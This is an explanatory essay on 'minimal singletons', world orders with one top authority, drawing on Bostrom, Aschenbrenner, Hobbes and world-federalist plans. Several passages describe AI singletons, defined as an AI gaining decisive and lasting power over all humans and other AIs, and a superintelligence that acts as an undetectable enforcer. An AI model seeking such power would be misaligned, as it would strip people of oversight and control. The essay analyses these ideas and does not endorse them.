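# Minimal singletons: how little global control a single top authority needs

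## What a singleton is and what would make one minimal

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to humanity's long-term future in remarks published in 2002. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the top agency two abilities. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

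A liberal state can tax, conscript and imprison its citizens, yet it leaves most of what they do alone. Perhaps an agency with those two powers could govern a planet in the same way. It might prevent nuclear war and the rise of rival powers, for example, without interfering in the governments, markets and ways of life beneath it. That would be a minimal singleton, and whether one is possible depends a good deal on what "minimal" means.

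Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. The extrapolation is loose, since units can grow for a very long time without their number falling to one. He adds that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every internal challenge. A bad one would then be a disaster without a remedy. When a single state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because no society would be outside it. Limiting what the singleton controls is one obvious way to limit the damage.

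### The forms it can take

Bostrom allows a singleton to take several forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. He also mentions a "transcending upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers.

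Two further forms have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. The "agency" would then be the shared values together with everyone who holds them, a use of the word that Bostrom admits is broad. The other form is a moral code that enforces itself. If the code tells followers to favour one another, staying outside becomes a greater disadvantage as the code spreads. If followers can also tell who complies and punish those who do not, even people who think the code is nonsense benefit from joining, and eventually everyone does. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of the whole world, which a universal habit of shaking hands would not do.

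These last cases show why the concept of a singleton is wider than that of world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains the latter as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. A code, which has no capital city or officials, is not such an authority. The entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent, which it might do with or without a government. A world government would also fail to be a singleton if it were too weak to put down a revolt by its largest members.

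Writers on artificial intelligence often use "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* defines an "AI singleton" as an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, uses "singleton" for a single system that takes over the world and then the universe. Bostrom's usage counts such a system as one of many possible singletons, and a singleton in his sense could also arise without a takeover.

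### Coordination problems

According to Bostrom, the republic, the machine and the moral code share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In his sense, a coordination problem arises when each party does what suits it best, given what the others are doing, and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together. (Game theorists often use the term for milder cases, such as settling which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by doing something different from the others.) In an arms race, for example, each state arms because its rivals might, and all of them pay for weapons that leave none of them safer. Bostrom's other examples are a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone could have shared, a world in which one state or group acquires a decisive technology and uses it to harm or dispossess the rest, and evolution towards beings that lack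 what we value.

That last example explains why Bostrom thinks the solution must sit at the very top. Suppose one country taxes its most productive activities so that art, play and friendship can survive alongside them. Its neighbours don't, and they grow faster. Eventually the country drops the policy or becomes irrelevant, because the selection it suppressed at home now operates among states. A singleton has no neighbours, so it doesn't face this selection. The strength of the argument depends on how intense the competition is, and rich countries today keep many unproductive customs without being conquered for them. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could change evolution's course if it is heading somewhere bad, but he does not claim to know that it is.

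### Decisive strategic advantage

Parties might set up a singleton by agreement, or one of them might get far enough ahead to impose one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination.

The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The usual test case is the United States in the first years after 1945. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a period in which only the Americans had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers argued for a preventive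 war. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader thought the early bombs might have been enough to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an economic alternative to conquest. When all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if advanced AI turns output into more labour, which makes more output, growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. In Forethought's simple model, a country's output at time *t* is *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. Its growth rate is then *k* times its current output, so the larger economy always grows faster and its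 share of world output climbs towards 100%. However, a country with less than half of world output could not pull away if the others traded among themselves, because together they would be the larger economy. The leader would also have to stop everyone else copying its inventions, which Forethought expects to be very difficult. A country that overcame both obstacles could reach a decisive advantage without attacking anyone.

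Bostrom distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. Pimpale notes this distinction but prefers to combine the two, counting a lead as decisive only if its holder plausibly has the political will to use it. Bostrom's approach is more useful for studying minimal singletons, because a minimal singleton is supposed to be an agency that could do a great deal but mostly does not.

### Three senses of "minimal"

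A singleton might be minimal because it has few functions, because it interferes little in daily life, or because it can do little. These senses are easy to confuse. When Bostrom writes that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure", he means that it need not significantly disrupt the lives of its inhabitants. Yet in the same paper he gives it the job of steering evolution, perhaps with separate tax codes for different kinds of mind and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. A year later he imagined a superintelligent machine whose presence is "virtually undetectable" from day to day, a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions such as security. This machine interferes little and may have few functions, but it is clearly capable of a great deal.

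Three imaginary singletons pull the senses apart.

An inspectorate could have only one function, preventing anyone from building a germ able to kill millions, and most people would still encounter it every week. Because the equipment fits in a garage, the inspectorate would keep a camera in every garage, read everyone's purchase records, license biology teachers and search homes without notice. It would also have the force to overrun any state that shut its inspectors out.

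Suppose a machine does hundreds of jobs, such as steadying the climate, calming financial panics, preventing epidemics, keeping small languages alive and settling border disputes before the parties are aware of them. Its adjustments are so slight that people attribute them to luck. It hardly interferes in daily life, but it has many functions and practically unlimited capability.

A singleton might be limited only in its capability. An example would be a council that rules a few million survivors of a catastrophe, and whose two thousand constables own the only guns left. The council has rules about diet, dress, schooling, rent and marriage, and its constables collect fines from people who break them. It could not watch every house or move a whole population. One modern battalion would defeat it, but none exist, and the constables arrest anyone who starts making rifles. Weak as it is, the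 council remains the top authority as long as everyone under it is weaker still.

In the 2014 reading group, a participant with the username diegocaleiro made a stranger proposal for limited capability, a specialist singleton that could hold back abrupt changes in evolution "and nothing else". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. His doubt is reasonable, because a singleton has to hold off every challenger, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and it is hard to see how such a general skill could be good for only one thing.

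The rest of this report uses "minimal singleton" in the first sense, to mean a singleton that acts only to perform a few stated functions and leaves everything else to lower-level units. A lower-level unit is any state, firm, community or individual that decides for itself beneath the singleton. This definition leaves open how much interference and how much capability the functions require. A function is a purpose, such as preventing engineered plagues, and a power is a means to it, such as searching homes. The singleton's mandate consists of the functions it has authority to perform and the powers it has authority to use. Its capability is what it could do if it chose to, whether or not its mandate allows it.

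### Control exercised and control available

Bostrom's definition makes it hard to say whether a very minimal agency would be a singleton. An agency that prevents nuclear war, blocks rivals and does nothing else has the first of his two powers. If it lives off an endowment and has never levied a tax or drawn a border, it is unclear whether it has the second, effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. If it does not, then an agency becomes less of a singleton as it becomes more minimal, and the idea of a minimal singleton starts to look like a contradiction.

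The second clause could be read to mean control that is actually exercised. This reading has some merit, because we say that a government has effective control of a province when it runs the province, and a government that has never collected any taxes there may only be claiming control. An untested ability is also hard to be sure of, even for the agency that is supposed to have it.

On the other reading, the clause means that the agency could tax or allocate territory if it chose. Bostrom's wording favours this, since he writes of "the ability to exert" control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) restates his definition with both clauses under the single word "capable". Bostrom's examples also support this reading. He counts the undetectable machine as a singleton without asking whether it collects taxes, and in the 2004 paper he says that a singleton can permit novelty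 and experiment because it can still intervene later if something turns malignant. Sebastian Hagen, another member of the reading group, argued more generally that whether an entity has supremacy doesn't depend on how much it uses it. His example was an AI with the goal "let human development continue normally, except for blocking existential catastrophes".

From here on, "control" means control available to the agency, whether or not the agency exerts it. This reading makes the second clause nearly redundant, because an agency that can defeat every challenger can usually make people pay taxes too, if only by ordering lower-level units to collect them. It is also a problem for anyone hoping for a harmless singleton, because the agency with the endowment qualifies only because it could tax everyone tomorrow.

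The first clause should also be read as covering only threats from other agents. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, objects that no agency can prevent every threat to its existence, since the end of the universe would very probably destroy all agencies whatever they did. Read literally, the clause would then rule out singletons altogether. The narrower reading avoids this and fits Bostrom's concern with supremacy, which is a matter of an agency's position relative to other agents.

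### Four positions

People who ask how little a singleton could control give four main answers. Some think a short list of functions is enough, because the singleton need only prevent a few catastrophes, such as the civilisation-wrecking invention in Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", and can leave the rest to lower-level units. Others accept the short list but argue that even one difficult function requires many powers, including inspection, licensing, taxation and force, that reach into most of life. A third group thinks a singleton's capability matters more than its mandate, because people under an agency that could do anything to them depend on its goodwill, whatever its charter says. A fourth group would have no single top authority and would keep many centres of power that compete with and learn from one another. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*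 argues that a world government would escape this pressure to compete and learn.

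## The case that a short list of functions is enough

A singleton could leave most of life alone if only a few problems need global solutions. Bostrom supplied most of the material for this argument, though he does not recommend acting on it. He gives no list of duties for his "rather minimalist structure", and the only ones he names for his "subtle enforcer" of background conditions are security and "some other minimal governmental tasks". He warns against picturing a singleton as an enormous ministry. Large human bureaucracies tend to micromanage and expand their powers, and some singletons might too, but he sees no reason to assume that all would. A good one might even maintain a variety of societies, so that a mistake in one would not be made everywhere.

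None of this settles which background conditions matter. Bostrom's fullest answer came fifteen years later, in a paper about dangerous inventions.

### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

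His main example is an altered history of physics. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long, because other people would have discovered it too. Governments might have closed physics departments, confiscated window panes and executed people caught with the wrong materials. Many cities would still have been destroyed, since some people in any large population would want to do it, whether from hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

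The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the one we live in now, states cannot watch their people closely enough to stop every determined individual or small group. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

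Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share. The Great Depression cut world output by 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. The high threshold helps the case for a minimal singleton, because nearly everything that governments disagree about falls well below it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

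### Four kinds of vulnerability

The glass-and-battery bomb, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", is his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage one success does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

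In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have something to gain from a devastating act. The example is a "safe first strike". During the later Cold War, each superpower had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially missiles on submarines, so an attacker could expect to be destroyed in return. If submarines had instead been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and warheads so fragile that one explosion would wreck others far away, whoever fired first would have come through almost unharmed. Even a government that didn't want war might then have fired, out of fear that the other side was about to.

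Type 2b covers damage that adds up from the small contributions of many people. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the world is heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. No single driver or farmer could cause that much warming, and each has an ordinary reason to keep emitting.

Bostrom reserves Type 0 for accidents that would have happened even if everyone involved had been well coordinated. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but their calculations could contain a mistake. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because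 they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two kinds of lithium would not contribute. If a government runs a risky test because it fears that an enemy will get there first, the case belongs under Type 2a, since the problem is the race.

### Policing and governance

Stopping invention everywhere would prevent all of these, but Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research could provide more time.

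Changing people's motives would not achieve much against easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. The effect is small because nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require, and the number might be one or thousands. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If each order of magnitude is equally likely for the number required, that averts disaster in about 10% of cases when the possibilities span three orders of magnitude, and in about 5% when they span six.

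He has two general remedies left. One is preventive policing, by which he means a state's ability to stop virtually any individual or small group from committing a highly illegal act, including people whom no punishment would deter. The other is global governance, the ability to solve the gravest coordination problems between states even when some have strong reasons to cheat or stay out.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, states would need preventive policing. The world might also need global governance, because one state that refused to police its people could endanger everyone else. If the threat were a germ that could kill billions, a well-run country that rejected surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would be in the same position as a failed state that shelters pirates.

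The "safe first strike" scenario calls for global governance. Domestic policing does little when the states themselves are the danger, and it could make things worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. A global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect all states for compliance, or it could keep its own arsenal in case some states cheat.

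Worse global warming also mainly requires governance, to make each state do its share. Emissions take years to build up, so a state can punish polluters afterwards, and it hardly matters if a few escape punishment. But another Type-2b problem Bostrom imagines, an invention that lets criminal organisations grow far larger than they can now, might require much stronger policing.

Neither policing nor governance deals well with surprising strangelets. A world authority could make every laboratory wait while physicists checked their calculations, which would be useful because one cautious laboratory achieves little if careless ones go ahead. But someone must first suspect that the calculations are wrong. Accidents of this sort are a good reason for Bostrom to say that policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, rather than all of them.

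### The candidate functions

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom limits the powers his argument supports. Policing has to suppress only acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and global governance has to deal only with disputes in which failure would mean devastation. It should be able to prevent war between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development and use of possible black-ball technologies, and manage the worst tragedies of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it. It does not need to be able to make states cooperate on anything else.

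This is persuasive because people can recover from some failures but not others. If two countries fail to agree on fishing quotas, they may lose a fishery, but the crews find other work, and perhaps the next two countries learn from the mistake. A failure to rule out a first strike may leave nobody able to learn from it. A top authority could therefore leave the fishery to the countries concerned, along with their schools, religions, welfare systems and most of their laws, even if it would have managed some of these better.

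The table adds three functions from Bostrom's earlier papers to the five that his 2019 paper supports.

| Function | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|
| Prevent war between great powers | Nuclear destruction or something comparable |
| Suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction | A standoff in which each side is tempted to strike first |
| Regulate possible black-ball technologies | Reckless development or use of an invention that could devastate civilisation |
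| Make sure every state can stop individuals from committing mass destruction | A single plot, hatched in the least careful country, that kills millions or billions |
| Manage the worst commons problems | Damage such as extreme warming, to which everyone adds a little |
| Stop any group from exploiting a decisive technological lead | Harm to the rest of humanity, or the loss of its resources |
| Prevent a race to colonise space | The waste of resources that everyone could have shared |
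| Steer evolution | The disappearance of the beings and activities we value |

Eight functions still make a short list, though the total depends on how finely one counts. The last differs most from the others because it involves managing an economy indefinitely. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and contract out more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the world is rich and busy but nobody in it is conscious. He suggests taxing this outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy things like friendship and art.

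Markets might not protect such minds, for three reasons. Powerful newcomers could rob them or have the law changed in the newcomers' favour. The minds' values could drift over the generations. And even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

Bostrom would have the singleton restrain only the mindless agents that threatened to crowd out the minds we care about, since many others would be harmless or useful. Someone who wanted a shorter list could drop this function and accept that risk.

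The other functions also require more power than their small number suggests. An institution that can stop a great power from going to war can presumably also make it sign a fishing treaty. Only the institution's mandate would then limit it, and critics doubt that a mandate can restrain such a powerful institution.

### The emergency-only superpower

Bostrom's most minimal suggestion requires no global institution. He writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower were dominant enough to impose a stabilisation scheme on everyone else "in a sufficiently dire emergency". Other countries would run their own affairs, perhaps for centuries, without a world parliament or a world tax, and the superpower would step in only if something threatened to devastate civilisation.

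How well this would work depends on how much warning the superpower gets. It could watch extreme warming develop for years before it forced other countries to cut their emissions. It might prevent a first strike just by being strong enough to defeat whoever was planning one. Easy nukes would be much harder to deal with. Bostrom points out that a blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. The superpower would have to build that system beforehand, in other countries as well as its own. It could promise to leave the system mostly switched off, but those countries would still have its cameras on their territory.

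### Aschenbrenner's bargain

*The free world must prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), proposes giving the rest of the world something in return for accepting a dominant power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to give whoever has it overwhelming military superiority. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would do decades' worth of military research in that time.

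He has little faith in a treaty to prevent the race. If a few months' lead could bring permanent dominance, each side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would fear that the other had already done so. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to get well ahead instead, by two years if possible. Once it is clear that they will win, they would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The Americans would guarantee not to interfere in their adversaries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if those countries accepted non-proliferation and safety norms. In a companion chapter, *IV. The Project*, he gives the American government the job of enforcing non-proliferation on the rest of the world.

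If the deal held, the result would be close to a minimal singleton. One power would be supreme and would police the most dangerous technologies, but the Chinese government would still govern China. The offer also has an advantage over simply announcing victory, because it gives the losing side a reason not to gamble on a last-minute attack.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs, and American military power backed the arrangement. He calls this the only path shown to work. Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts some of the credit for there being only nine nuclear-armed states, but he also cites the nuclear age as a failure of coordination, since decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. The United States also made that bargain while it could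 still be destroyed by the Soviet Union, so the precedent is weak evidence about whether a country without rivals would keep its promises.

Others who expect a dominant coalition would attach different terms. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, under which democracies would share the benefits of AI with countries that support their strategy for promoting democracy. Much like Aschenbrenner's proposal, this combines military superiority with shared benefits, but it gives up non-interference because the coalition would concern itself with how other countries are governed.

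Forethought's *AGI and World Government* stays closer to the minimal version. It considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a world government in practice without anyone planning it. It recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under explicitly interim arrangements, and that countries outside the coalition receive major benefits and credible reassurance. The interim status matters because a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out.

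*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that any such plan depends on the right side winning, and that supporters generally don't predict victory with much confidence. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay with events up to May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true or were on course, but there was no coordinated democratic coalition, and the United States had loosened its export controls. The bargain belongs to a later stage and could still happen, though the political groundwork Aschenbrenner wanted was mostly missing.

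### Few purposes, unspecified means

The argument from vulnerability makes a good case that a singleton could have few purposes. People can accept it without agreeing on how to live, because almost everyone wants to avoid devastation. Bostrom suggests that even someone who cares about national sovereignty might reasonably choose a world government if the alternative were a nuclear holocaust. But he says the argument supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also sets aside most of the dangers of surveillance and world government, and doesn't judge whether they would be good or bad on balance.

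He says much less about what the singleton may do to achieve its purposes. Nuclear disarmament inspectors would have "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary", and he says the argument does not require the authority to use only fully legitimate means. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference has a similar gap. To enforce non-proliferation, the Americans would have to know what went on in Chinese laboratories and data centres, and his own worry about secret crash programmes is a reason to look closely. A long lead would ease that worry, because a late starter could not catch up. But a cheap bioweapon could kill millions of people without matching American power.

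A function described in the same few words can require very different amounts of control in different circumstances. To stop people from making nuclear bombs, an authority can concentrate on the few places able to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. If a bomb took only glass, metal and a battery, the authority would have to watch almost everyone, because almost everyone has those materials.

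## The case that a short list of functions needs a long list of powers

Critics of the short list argue that each function requires a set of powers, so a top authority with even one serious job would end up with most of a government's powers.

Thomas Hobbes made this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. He wrote that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means. For Hobbes, the end was peace, and the means included an army, courts, taxes and control over what people could preach and publish. A sovereign could give away lesser rights, such as minting coins or buying first in the markets, and still protect his subjects. But if he gave up control of the army, nobody would enforce his judges' rulings, and if he gave up the power to tax, he couldn't pay the army. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords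 and Commons each held part of these powers.

### What counts as one function

The number of functions a singleton has depends on whether we count the harms it prevents, the objects it controls or the powers it uses. Preventing engineered pandemics is one function if we count harms. We can count the powers involved by following an imaginary authority as it tries to do the job.

Suppose the authority begins with the lightest measure available and asks companies that make DNA to order to refuse sequences from dangerous viruses. A group that wants such a virus can buy a second-hand machine and make the DNA itself, so the authority starts to license laboratories and their equipment. Some licence holders will lie, so it also needs inspectors. A laboratory that fears inspection can move to a country that turns inspectors away, and the authority then needs sanctions against that country. It also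 needs border controls, because vials are easy to smuggle. A vaccine company that loses its licence by mistake will want to appeal, and a national court may not be enough if the ruling is to bind governments as well as companies. All of this needs funding every year, even when there are no incidents.

The authority still has only one purpose, but it now uses licensing, inspection, sanctions, border control, adjudication and funding, and it controls objects ranging from DNA machines to luggage.

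European Union law contains a similar distinction. Gareth Davies (2015), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the Shadow of Purposive Competence*, separates purposive powers, which a treaty defines by a goal (such as doing whatever public order requires), from sector-specific powers, which it defines by a field (such as setting income tax or writing safety rules for trains). A purely purposive power has to serve its goal, but it has no limit on its subject matter or the breadth of its effects. The EU's main power to harmonise national laws exists to create an internal market, and Davies points out that internal market law now affects welfare states, culture and legal systems.

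Most of the candidate functions for a minimal singleton are purposive in this sense. The list is so short partly because it names harms without limiting the fields in which the authority can act. A charter could limit both the purpose and the field, and Davies says that most regulatory powers do. For example, a charter might let the authority prevent engineered pandemics only by regulating DNA synthesis. The authority then could not search people's luggage, but it also could not stop someone who started from a natural sample and never ordered any DNA.

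Alexander Hamilton thought this problem ruled out fixed limits on any power of defence. In *Federalist No. 23*, written in 1787 to win support for the proposed American constitution, he argued that nobody can foresee every danger to a nation or every means of meeting it. He conceded that the argument would fail if someone could show that the dangers fall within "certain determinate limits". Nuclear weapons come fairly close to meeting this condition as long as they require plutonium or enriched uranium. Engineered pandemics do not, because an attacker can read the charter and choose a method it leaves out.

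### A test of separability

One can test claims like Hobbes's by asking whether an authority could perform a function reliably without a given power. If it could, the function is separable from that power. This test easily removes some powers from the list. For example, an authority that prevents pandemics does not need to set interest rates or decide who may marry.

Hobbes's list of powers a state needs was too long, though much of it has lasted. He was right that a state could do without a monopoly on coinage, but he thought it would collapse if it gave up control of doctrine. Many states have since stopped licensing books and sermons, and they have not fallen into civil war as a result. They have kept their armies, courts and taxes.

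The test is less clear for three of the candidate functions: preventing engineered pandemics, preventing war between great powers, and limiting extreme warming.

The powers an authority needs to prevent pandemics may depend on how reliably it must prevent them. If it holds the chance of a catastrophic release to 1% a year, the chance of at least one release in a century is about 63%. To bring that down to 10%, it must hold the yearly chance to about 0.1%. Spot checks on licensed laboratories might be enough to achieve 1%, while 0.1% might require searches of private homes. In that case, the authority would need the power to search homes only under the stricter standard. Nobody has the data to say which measures would achieve which figure.

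There are detailed plans for preventing war between great powers. *Themes in World Federalism* explains that after the Second World War, "minimalists" wanted a world government with only the powers it needed to enforce peace, while "maximalists" thought that peace also depended on social and economic justice. The best-known minimalist plan, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's *World Peace through World Law* (1958), aimed only to abolish war.

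Joseph Preston Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes what this single aim involved. Over ten years, all states would give up their armed forces, leaving a World Peace Force as the only armed force. The world's people would elect the United Nations General Assembly, which would take charge of peace and security. The Security Council and its veto would disappear. New world courts could try individuals, including heads of government. A World Equity Tribunal of 15 people, elected for life, would propose settlements to political disputes that ordinary courts could not resolve. A settlement would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly agreed, and would be backed by economic and military sanctions. The plan also made the Charter easier to amend, so that the organisation's powers could grow.

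Abolishing war clearly requires force, since someone has to stop a state that secretly rearms. The need for the tribunal is less clear. Soldiers can keep two armies apart without anyone deciding who owns the land between them, but the quarrel continues and the soldiers may have to stay for generations. The authority can do without the tribunal if preventing war means stopping the next attack, but probably not if it means removing the reasons for attack.

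In 1961, American and Soviet negotiators produced a package similar to Clark and Sohn's, though they were not trying to found a world government. According to Baratta, their McCloy-Zorin agreement combined disarmament with inspectors whom no state could veto, a UN peace force and procedures for settling disputes. That two rival governments thought disarmament required so much else suggests that Clark and Sohn did not add powers only because they liked world government. Neither plan took effect, so there is no evidence about how either would have worked.

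Testing powers one at a time can make them all look dispensable, even when a singleton needs at least one of them. To limit extreme warming, for example, a singleton could tax carbon, give each state an emissions quota or ban the most polluting equipment. It could do without any one of these powers if it had another. It makes more sense to test sets of powers, since more than one set may be enough for the same function. Some sets also interfere less than others. A quota that each state meets in its own way interferes much less with households than a world tax on their fuel.

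### The function of staying in power

A singleton has to remain the singleton, whatever its other functions. Bostrom develops this point in section 11 of *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he imagines a war over resources among many kinds of minds. He supposes that advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan them and by altering their own motives, so the winning alliance would never split. Since it could enforce basic laws on its members, the alliance would be a kind of singleton. Bostrom suggests that people could reach the same result with less loss by creating a singleton without the war.

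An alliance like this has no external enemies left, but Bostrom says it must also prevent any challenge to its constitution from arising within. Even without a rebellion, if one kind of agent earns more or multiplies faster than the rest, it may eventually control most of the world's resources, and then the constitution will last only as long as it suits that kind. The alliance must therefore influence which kinds of agent do well. The separate tax codes and the ban on the most dangerous agents serve this purpose, and Bostrom's conclusion adds restrictions on what some agents may own.

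This is a problem for anyone who hoped to shorten the list of functions by leaving out the steering of evolution. A singleton could choose not to protect art and friendship from competition, but it can't so easily choose not to protect itself, and protecting itself would take the same taxes and bans.

Later in the same section, Bostrom remarks that a singleton could be "rather minimalist". This is consistent with these taxes and bans if he means only that it would interfere little in daily life. A small difference in tax rates might be enough to stop one group from pulling ahead, and most people would hardly notice it. The remark is harder to reconcile with the taxes and bans if it means that a singleton would need few functions and powers, because someone would have to put every agent in a tax class, check that it still belonged there and watch for new kinds of agent.

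The faster a challenger grows, the less time a singleton can let an experiment run before intervening. A faction that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and doubles its share every year would own about a thousandth after ten years, which looks harmless, but more than half after nineteen. To stop the faction in time, the singleton would need good records of who owned what and would have to act while the danger still looked speculative. Bostrom thinks the population of minds that run on computers might double within days, which could leave the singleton much less time.

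But his argument sets a demanding standard, because it is about what a singleton needs "in order to be assured of stability". A singleton that only needed to be fairly safe for a few centuries could ignore most small factions and act against the ones that armed themselves. It might also let people amend its constitution, so that a growing group could change the rules lawfully, but the group could then use amendments to remove the limits that kept the singleton minimal.

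Even Bostrom does not want a singleton to prevent every dangerous kind of agent from arising. He says this might require banning individual experiment and social reorganisation, and he regards such a "fossilized" world as undesirable.

### Asteroid defence and the world state

Defence against asteroids should be the function most likely to need few powers. An asteroid has no allies and cannot adapt to a defence, and astronomers can often calculate its path years ahead. The danger seems to have the determinate limits that Hamilton asked for.

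The political theorist Pavel Dufek argues in *Why a World State Is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense* (2019) that even planetary defence requires a world state. He is responding to a "semi-cosmopolitan" proposal for a three-layer Planetary Council, which would have more central power than any existing international body but would not be a world government and would leave states as the main actors. Dufek argues that if people want an effective and lasting defence, they will need a global authority that can legitimately coerce. He takes no position on whether a world state would be a good thing.

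Dufek first argues that because asteroid defence could involve powerful lasers and nuclear weapons, everyone needs to know who may use them and under what rules. International law has been developing into many overlapping bodies of rules that sometimes conflict, with no common authority above them. Dufek thinks this flexible arrangement may suit commercial law but is a poor way to control nuclear weapons. He wants a single set of enforceable rules that applies to everyone.

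Asteroid defence also needs priority over other causes, such as reducing poverty. Dufek doubts that governments will put it first unless people accept asteroids as a threat to human survival that overrides ordinary politics. Scholars of international relations call this treatment of a threat "securitisation". Once it succeeds, everyone must comply with the chosen plan, which leaves little room for local self-government. Dufek concludes that asteroid defence conflicts with subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level able to perform it effectively.

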